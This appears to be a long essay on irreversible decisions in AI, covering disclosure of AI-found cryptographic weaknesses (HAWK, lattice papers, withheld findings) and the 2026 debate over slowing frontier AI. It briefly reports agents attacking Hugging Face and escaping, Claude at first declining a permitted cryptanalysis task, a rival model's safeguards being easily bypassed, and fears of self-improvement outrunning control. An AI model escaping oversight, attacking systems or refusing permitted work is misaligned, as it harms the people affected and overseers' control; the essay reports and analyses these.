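A company cannot take back a published mathematical attack once someone has read it. The attack also spreads more easily than a model's weights, because its central idea may fit into a sentence, while weights are large files that some people lack the hardware to run. After publication, the company can only help repair the systems that the attack threatens.

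In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious case is detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A general idea can also be dangerous if a capable reader can work out the details, which Bostrom calls an "idea hazard". Even showing that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, makes others more likely to attempt it and succeed.

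News that a weakness exists gives anyone who hears it a reason to keep looking, even without the details. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a case in which encouragement had a similar effect. The company asked Claude to improve the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. Claude at first would not try, saying there was nothing easy to find. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and give up. After more encouragement, Claude found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though it does not threaten full AES.

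Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable.

### When publication helps defenders more

Publication also informs the people who could fix the problem. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe write that attackers gain little from publication if they would have learned the same thing anyway or cannot use it. They write that defenders gain most if publication draws more people into looking for a fix, an effective fix exists, and it is easy to get everyone to adopt it.

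Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work. Cryptography is a mixed case, since replacements for the older methods exist but installing them everywhere takes years.

### HAWK

A digital signature lets a browser check that it has reached the real website. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, to find signature methods that would withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone managed to build one, could break most of today's methods. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then offered only to selected defenders, worked with one of the company's researchers and found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

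Mathematicians had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's design would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find one until Claude did. An attack on the smallest version now takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, roughly 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the lost security, but it would also have removed many of HAWK's advantages over its rivals.

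Anthropic told the designers in June, at least four weeks before it published the full method and working code on 28 July. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the contest the next day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Most of the harm fell on the designers. They included researchers from Leiden University and from Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

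Anthropic could not take the attack back after publishing it, but this was a poor reason to withhold it, because nobody was relying on HAWK. Withholding it would have been more dangerous, because NIST might have made HAWK a standard, and defenders could then have had to replace it in products all over the world.

The other material Anthropic released that day is harder to judge. It includes the prompts and some of Claude's reasoning from the AES work, and a set of test problems for measuring how well models break ciphers. Researchers can use it to check the results and find weak ciphers early. But others may learn from it how to direct a model at a cipher still in use, and the withdrawal of HAWK does not reduce that risk.

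### The lattice papers

NIST has already adopted several "post-quantum" standards, meant to resist quantum computers. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November an internal Claude model found a new quantum algorithm for some of these problems.

Cryptographers normally make a method safer by enlarging its keys. The new algorithm means that enlarging the keys in these standards would add much less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. At the sizes in use, however, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Previously known attacks would take far fewer operations, and even those are impractical. Anthropic published three other papers at the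 same time, whose results support the security of lattice cryptography.

Anthropic had shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers and found no practical threat to the standards. The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would ever make the standards easier to break. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

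Publication probably helped defenders more than attackers by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria. An attacker would need both a better algorithm and a quantum computer that does not exist yet, whereas defenders can respond now. CIRG advised them to combine methods with different mathematical foundations and to build systems that let engineers replace a failed method quickly. The second precaution makes the choice of a standard easier to reverse. But about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, and Anthropic cannot withdraw its paper if someone makes the attack practical in 2035.

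The immediate harm was confusion, as rumours spread for two weeks before publication, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the main encryption methods in use today. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported the panel's launch on 29 November, a day before the public could see what it was reviewing. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, observed that people took the existence of a group meant to calm them as evidence of a catastrophe. She argued that everyone should have waited for the results. That was reasonable advice about papers due within days, but it is less useful when nobody has promised to publish anything.

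### The unpublished discoveries

On 2 December the US intelligence agency NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A mathematician told Paoletto (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*) that such a warning from NSA was rare.

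Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

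*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods or said how badly the discoveries weaken them. But it is hard to tell people what to replace without giving clues. NSA's guidance listed methods to remove. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this list that the discovery might be an attack on widely used "elliptic curve" methods that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves was broken, in the broad sense cryptographers give that word. Nobody has confirmed either report. If they are right, anyone who wants to repeat the discovery knows where to start. The news that two companies succeeded separately also suggests that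 a third could.

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | Unpublished discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the public learned** | The full attack, with code | The full results, with computer-checked proofs | That weaknesses exist |
| **Who knew before the public** | The designers, the US government and some companies | Several cryptographers | The US government, its British partner and some companies |
| **Who could still respond** | The designers, by withdrawing HAWK | Standards bodies and organisations choosing new systems | Anyone able to switch, though without knowing which systems are most urgent |
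| **Who bore the cost** | The designers | Mainly people alarmed by the rumours | Organisations that must switch quickly, and possibly people whose messages someone has recorded |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He added that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement that way. Organisations that run their own older systems have to find and replace the old encryption methods themselves.

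### How silence can be irreversible

Someone who keeps a discovery secret can still publish it later, but the delay can do harm that publishing won't undo. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and store them until there is a way to read them. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September that it was one of their leading concerns. Switching to a better method protects only messages sent afterwards, because nobody can add new encryption to a copy in someone else's archive.

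The cryptographer Michele Mosca has proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is switching in time. Let x be the number of years for which its data must stay secret, y the number of years it needs to switch, and z the number of years until someone can read the old encryption. Some of the data will be exposed if:

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital needs four years to switch to new encryption, and someone will be able to break the old encryption in eight. If the records must stay secret for five years, only those sent in the last year before the switch are at risk. If they must stay secret for ten, all records sent during the four years are at risk, and each month sooner that the hospital switches protects another month of records. For similar reasons, a NIST expert told AIwire (2024) that organisations needed to solve the problem 10 to 15 years before a quantum computer capable of breaking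 the encryption exists. An attack that works on ordinary computers could greatly shorten the time until someone can break the old encryption.

Most signatures do not face the same danger, because a forger has to deceive someone while people still accept the old method. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for replacing both kinds of cryptography. The government's milestone is 2030 for replacing the methods that set up encryption keys and 2031 for replacing signatures, and NIST will disallow the old methods after 2035 (EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026)). Just over five weeks after publishing this timetable, NIST said it would soon issue a faster one.

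If the companies had said nothing, organisations might have kept to the slower timetable and exposed more data. Governments may already have made this mistake. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses for some time and kept them secret to exploit them, though he has no evidence that it did. If it did, an earlier warning could have made the switch cheaper and protected messages that can no longer be secured.

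### Delayed disclosure

Project Glasswing followed the usual practice in software security, which is to tell the software's maker about a flaw first and publish the details later, customarily after 90 days. This practice is a compromise between silence and immediate publication.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, studies how long the wait should be. In its model, a software maker chooses when to release a patch after learning when the flaw will become public. The maker pays the full cost of hurrying but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically releases the patch later than is best for society. A publication deadline makes the maker hurry, because attacks become more likely once the flaw is public. The paper also finds that allowing more time does not always lead to a better patch.

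As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that producing a patch in t months costs the maker 36/t. Until the patch is ready, attackers who find the flaw themselves do harm worth 1 a month while it is secret, and the harm rises to 9 a month if it is public. The maker bears a quarter of the harm and chooses the patch date that minimizes its total cost.

| Policy | Patch arrives after | Cost of the patch | Harm | Total |
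|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish at once** | 4 months | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| **Publish after six months** | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Never publish** | 12 months | 3 | 12 | 15 |

Publishing a flaw immediately gets it patched fastest but does the most harm before the patch arrives. Without a deadline, the maker takes twice as long as it should. The six-month deadline does the least harm overall, because the maker finishes the patch just before the flaw becomes public.

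### When the fix takes years

This works only if the threat of publication can produce a fix in time. No single maker can fix cryptography that is already in use, because banks, hospitals, phone companies and governments all have to change their own systems. Both ends of a connection must also support the new method before either can use it.

Suppose the switch takes 60 months whatever anyone publishes. With the same monthly harms as before, and leaving out the cost of the work, the total harm is 60 if the attack stays secret until the end and 6 + 54 × 9 = 492 if it is published after six months. A finder who followed the usual practice of publishing after 90 days would leave people exposed for years and have no way to take the attack back.

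But under complete secrecy, organisations have no new reason to hurry, so a warning without the method can be better than either secrecy or full publication. A warning might raise the monthly harm by encouraging more people to look for the weakness. If it shortened the switch from 60 months to 36, though, it would still reduce the total harm as long as the monthly harm rose by less than two-thirds. Nobody knows the real figures, but a warning is more likely to reduce the total harm if it contains clear instructions and few clues about the weakness.

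A hurried switch is also risky. Soghoian fears that organisations will cause outages by replacing important systems without proper planning or testing. He quotes Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, who considers the switch a strategic priority but not an emergency. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to move quickly.

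Withholding the method helps only until someone else finds it. If open models trail closed ones in mathematics by a few months, as AISI estimates they do in hacking, others could make the same discoveries well before 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making these discoveries, and Johnson reports that both companies oppose restrictions on cryptographic research by American AI companies. They have a commercial interest in that position, but it is supported by the fact that they found weaknesses separately.

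The companies' joint statement gives no date for publishing the details. A fixed deadline would be risky, but an open-ended delay prevents outside experts from checking whether the danger is as limited as officials say. The companies could instead publish once the most important systems have switched, and until then let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence, as several did with the lattice papers. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the unpublished discoveries have promised to keep them secret. He argues that intelligence and national security officials should not be the only ones to decide whether to conceal a weakness.

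## The 2026 call to slow frontier AI and the accelerationist reply

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of all frontier models, the most capable AI models. His opponents replied that a slowdown only looks reversible, because although careful developers could speed up again at any time, someone less careful might by then have a permanent lead.

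### Amodei's reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing frontier AI. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but he thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

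Amodei thinks that calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period were too weak to show researchers much about the dangers, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal. He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers "an extra year or two" to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), it could greatly reduce the risk. His argument fits the economists' condition for option value, that waiting is worth something only if one learns from it.

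He proposed that companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. According to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also agreed with the call to slow down.

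### The November commitments

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He again rejected stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expected great benefits from it, and believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and block models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards.

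Anthropic took two further steps without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days initially. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. No particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff also moved from making models more capable to alignment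 and other projects.

A waiting period needs rules about what counts as a new model and what the developer may do with it during that period. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a coded fingerprint of the weights, then use that version only for safety testing until the period ends. Training could continue. If training also had to stop, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better training methods would accumulate during the pause and could then be used all at once. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when a newly corrected model is needed to counter a harmful one.

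Like OpenAI's pauses that summer, both steps are easy to reverse except for the time they use up.

### The accelerationist reply

The case against slowing down is older than Amodei's essays. In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October, he argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder".

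In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the lives that could be lost through delay more carefully. He compares the decision to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who must choose whether and when to have bypass surgery. The operation might kill the patient at once, but every day without it carries a small risk of death, and those risks add up. The best choice depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might likewise kill people or cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. Amodei also feels the danger of delay, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

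President Donald Trump answered the September essay within two days. He told reporters that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". According to Stanciuc, he accepted that guardrails were possible but complained that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that a country can win the race either by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model do not suit open weights, and China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. The downloads are good evidence of influence in developing countries, but not of a lead in capability, because a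 country that publishes its best weights also gives them to its rivals.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wants product liability, not government approval, to discipline them. Amodei also wants to keep liability but does not think it is enough. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful if it can afford to repair the harm it does, but it works less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth or leave nobody to sue.

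Taken together, the accelerationist argument against careful developers depends on four premises:

1. Caution costs a lot of time.
2. The lost time passes the lead to someone else.
3. The new leader is less careful, or would put AI to worse use.
4. The careful developer cannot regain the lead.

If all four are true, a developer that slows down makes the world less safe and cannot correct its mistake.

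### How much time caution costs

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has a model of how quickly AI might take over AI research. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used it to estimate how much a waiting period would delay important milestones if developers kept to it throughout.

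| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Full automation of AI research** (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60–90 days |
| **Automation of nearly all white-collar work** (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months, for a wait of 60–90 days |
| **Superintelligence** (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies to one model after another. The total delay is not much longer because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) made a simpler estimate: if there were six more generations of models before people lost control, and research stopped completely during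 each wait, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice the modelled figure.

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would have an even smaller effect, putting off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low. He considers the transfer of staff separately, and it may matter more. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. Both can be right, because a company may lose much of its commercial lead through a delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

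These figures all come from one model and carry wide uncertainty. If they are even roughly right, neither step sacrifices much time. Gould and Bostock point out that both also fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei himself thought could make a great difference. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop.

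Even a short delay could lead to many deaths if superintelligence would have prevented them. About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. If superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is much more than anyone should expect, a 37-day delay would lead to about 6.3 million deaths. But about 8.2 billion people are alive, so the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,300. For a 126-day delay, the threshold is 0.26 points.

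Nobody knows whether a waiting period would achieve this. To support the 14-day wait, someone who puts the danger at 10% need only believe that waiting would lower it to 9.9%. Someone who thinks, like Trump, that the feared events will not happen will see only the drawbacks of waiting. The two sides therefore disagree more about how large the danger is, and how much safety research could reduce it, than about the value of time.

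The first premise also assumes that careless development is faster. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, rejects this on accelerationist grounds, adapting a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Some evidence from 2026 supports this view. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for weeks. A shorter pause in May, when staff first noticed agents escaping, might have saved time overall. But this supports precautions that prevent failures serious enough to cause longer delays, not every kind of delay.

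Investors did not treat Anthropic's steps as a disaster either. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, had already observed that a slower pace could help the leading companies strategically, however sincere they were. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself, and noted in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. The launch went ahead in November and raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

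### Who would take the lead

If Anthropic slows down alone, another American company, most likely OpenAI, will benefit first, whereas China will benefit first if every American company slows down. Accelerationists sometimes treat these cases as the same, but a delay long enough for Anthropic to lose its lead over OpenAI may hardly affect the American lead over China.

The available measures put the American lead over China at four months to a year. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Mozilla puts the gap between open and closed models at four months, and AISI puts it at four to seven months in hacking. These gaps roughly indicate the national lead, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. None of the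 three figures covers everything that companies have built but not released.

| | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **37-day delay** | 30% of the lead | 20% | 10% |
| **126-day delay** | All of it | 69% | 35% |

So the 14-day wait would not by itself give China the lead, even if every American company adopted it and no Chinese company did. The 60-day wait might, if the lead is as short as Mozilla's figure suggests. A slowdown of one or two years almost certainly would, unless China slowed down too.

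The comparison may exaggerate how much ground China would gain. Companies that are behind learn from the leader's publications and can train their own models on its models' answers, so a slower leader would give them less to copy. The United States can also hold back its rivals in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei responds to the argument about China by saying America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that he supports three bills to restrain China's progress. But export controls on chips take time to work.

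Some people who want a much longer slowdown also accept that the lead is too short for America to manage it alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Häggström, by contrast, thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

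If the rivals slow down together, none of them has to lose its lead to another. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to develop ways to control the pace of AI, and Amodei requested an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sacks advised companies to slow down without asking for anything, but this would expose each of them to the loss of its lead that accelerationists warn about. The White House has since moved somewhat towards Amodei's position. He notes that it has endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

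### Whether the new leader would be less careful

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a six-month pause in 2023, has a panel of experts grade developers' safety practices. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Every other company graded got a D or lower, including the American companies xAI and Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute has a cause to promote, and the grades depend heavily on what each company chooses to publish. But the grades are consistent with what happened in 2026, when simple techniques usually defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 but not those of Claude.

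By this measure, the public would lose little if Anthropic's delay helped OpenAI or Google, and more if it helped xAI or a Chinese developer. Two American companies did about as badly as the Chinese ones, so nationality is not the best guide. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3 for eleven days of safety work. That may have been too little, but it was more than xAI appears to have done before it let people edit photographs of strangers.

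A better grade than its rivals' does not make a company safe either. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Who builds a superintelligent system first matters much less if even the most careful developer would probably lose control of it. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he sees little benefit in the company staying ahead to set an example.

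Amodei's worry about China is only partly about carelessness. An authoritarian government might keep a powerful model under perfect control and use it to oppress its own people or dominate other countries. Grades for safety practice do not measure that danger, which would be a reason to protect the American lead even if Chinese developers had the best safeguards. The strength of that reason depends on how much one trusts the American government and a few American companies with the same power.

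### Whether a lost lead can be regained

Google and Anthropic held back their chatbots in 2022, and both had caught up with OpenAI technically within about three years. This is the best evidence against the accelerationists on this point. Companies and countries that are behind can also hire from the leader, read its papers and buy more chips.

Recursive self-improvement could make that experience a poor guide. Suppose that two developers follow the same path six months apart, and that automated research then makes progress ten times faster. The second developer is still six months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in that time as it once would have made in five years. The leader might use that advantage to stop everyone else from catching up, if it wanted to. A delay just before the acceleration could therefore have far worse consequences than the same delay in 2022.

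But if progress is ten times faster, a mistake that once took a year to become dangerous takes about five weeks, so the leader also has less time to notice and correct it. The acceleration that would make a lost lead irreversible would do the same to a lost chance to check a model. This is why both camps care so much about the next few years. Pointing out that one of these losses would be permanent doesn't settle the disagreement, because the other would be too.

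Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position. He prefers pacing, in which developers go faster when security and public institutions can cope and slower when they cannot. A developer that paces keeps its staff, its computers and some of its lead, so it can speed up again if a rival gets close. It is less clear how anyone would enforce pacing, and Leicht admits that its supporters have not agreed on what it means.

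### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe how competition can lead developers to take risks that none of them would otherwise choose. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster is equally bad for everyone.

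The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, that the leader is 0.2 ahead and that e is 1. If the leader takes full precautions, the second team can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.8. It prefers this to losing, although it means a 20% chance of disaster. The leader responds by reducing its own safety, the second team reduces its safety further, and so on until the second team has no precautions left to give up. The leader then wins with a safety level of 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If Δ is the leader's advantage, its final safety level is:

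s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

| Leader's advantage | Risk of disaster, e = 1 | Risk of disaster, e = 0.5 | Risk of disaster, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| **0.2** | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| **0.5** | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Adding teams increases the risk because it tends to narrow the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the leader's average advantage is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With full enmity, the average risk rises from 67% to 83%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the risk can increase as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety it has to sacrifice.

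These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single winner, a fixed tradeoff between safety and speed, and no government to set rules. It does explain why accelerationists and their critics can both appeal to the idea of a race. A careful developer has more room to take precautions if it is further ahead, which supports the accelerationists' advice not to give up a lead. But a lead makes the world safer only if the developer uses it to take those precautions. Building a lead may also make rivals work harder to catch up, as Amodei acknowledges when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

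The model also suggests that reducing enmity between teams helps, for example through an agreement to share the benefits of AI, because a team that can accept losing has less reason to cut corners. Talk of a winner-take-all contest has the opposite effect, even if the speaker only wants his own side to hurry.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have clauses about less careful rivals in their safety policies. OpenAI's clause, added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other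 developer's.

By 2024 Anthropic had a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add only a little to the existing risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In the third version of the policy, adopted in 2026, Anthropic promises that while it is ahead it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a lead.

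These clauses are a direct answer to the accelerationists. If a company may speed up as soon as a reckless rival catches up, its caution cannot give that rival a permanent advantage. The clauses also make a safety promise more believable, because few people would expect a company to follow expensive rules while it went out of business.

But under the Anthropic clause, the company is supposed to act much like the leader in the race model, which is as careful as its lead allows. That offers good protection when the lead is long but almost none when two companies are level, even though the temptation to neglect safety is strongest in a close race. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

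OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival prevents the worst spiral, in which two companies keep undercutting each other. But both could still lower their standards to just above those of a third company that has no such rule. The reasoning about small additions to risk has the same weakness as Z.ai's possible defence of GLM-5.3, because the additions can build up.

The clauses could also discourage a race. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players often do well by cooperating as long as the other player does. If OpenAI knows that Anthropic will keep its safeguards only while OpenAI keeps its own, it has a reason not to be the first to drop them. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing. Outsiders can test a released model's safeguards but cannot see whether a company is already using an untested model to build the next one. A company that wrongly suspects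 a rival of doing so might relax its own rules, and the rival might then follow.

For this reason, embedded evaluators may do more to prevent a race than the 14-day wait. They could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises without revealing how capable the others' models were. In the race model, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Karpf objects that bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as his precedent, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

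So far, the clauses have not stopped either company from acting cautiously on its own. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic postponed its pretraining run that November, without waiting for competitors to do the same. But both delays were short, and neither company has yet had to choose between keeping its safeguards and falling far behind.

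## What the cases have in common, and who paid for each error

The seven cases involve different products, but they can be compared by what the people in charge believed they could undo and who bore the consequences if they were wrong.

| Decision | How they treated it | What they could stop | What they could not recall or repair | Who gained | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google and Anthropic hold back chatbots, 2022** | Launching might do lasting damage to trust or start a race | The wait, at any time | Lost months and the consumer lead | OpenAI | Both companies; people who would have used the chatbots sooner |
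| **OpenAI updates GPT-4o; xAI lets Grok edit photographs, 2025** | Reversible | Both features | Advice already followed; saved pictures | Possibly X, through record engagement | GPT-4o's users; people in the photographs |
| **OpenAI delays GPT-2's weights, 2019; Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's, 2026** | Irreversible | Their own distribution | Copies | People who wanted to run the models themselves | Researchers who waited for GPT-2; anyone attacked with GLM-5.3 |
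| **Replit's agent works on a live database, 2025; OpenAI tests hacking agents, 2026** | Reversible | The agents | Private data that OpenAI's agents had exposed | The developers, through faster work | Replit's customer, briefly; Hugging Face; OpenAI |
| **Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview; the US government forces Fable 5 offline, 2026** | Cyberattacks would be irreversible | Access, within hours | Code already written; eighteen days of use | Selected defenders; possibly rivals | Excluded companies; Anthropic and its customers |
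| **Anthropic and OpenAI publish some cryptographic weaknesses and withhold others, 2026** | Publication is irreversible | Their silence, at any time | Published attacks; messages recorded in the meantime | Standards bodies and future users | HAWK's designers; organisations that must switch quickly |
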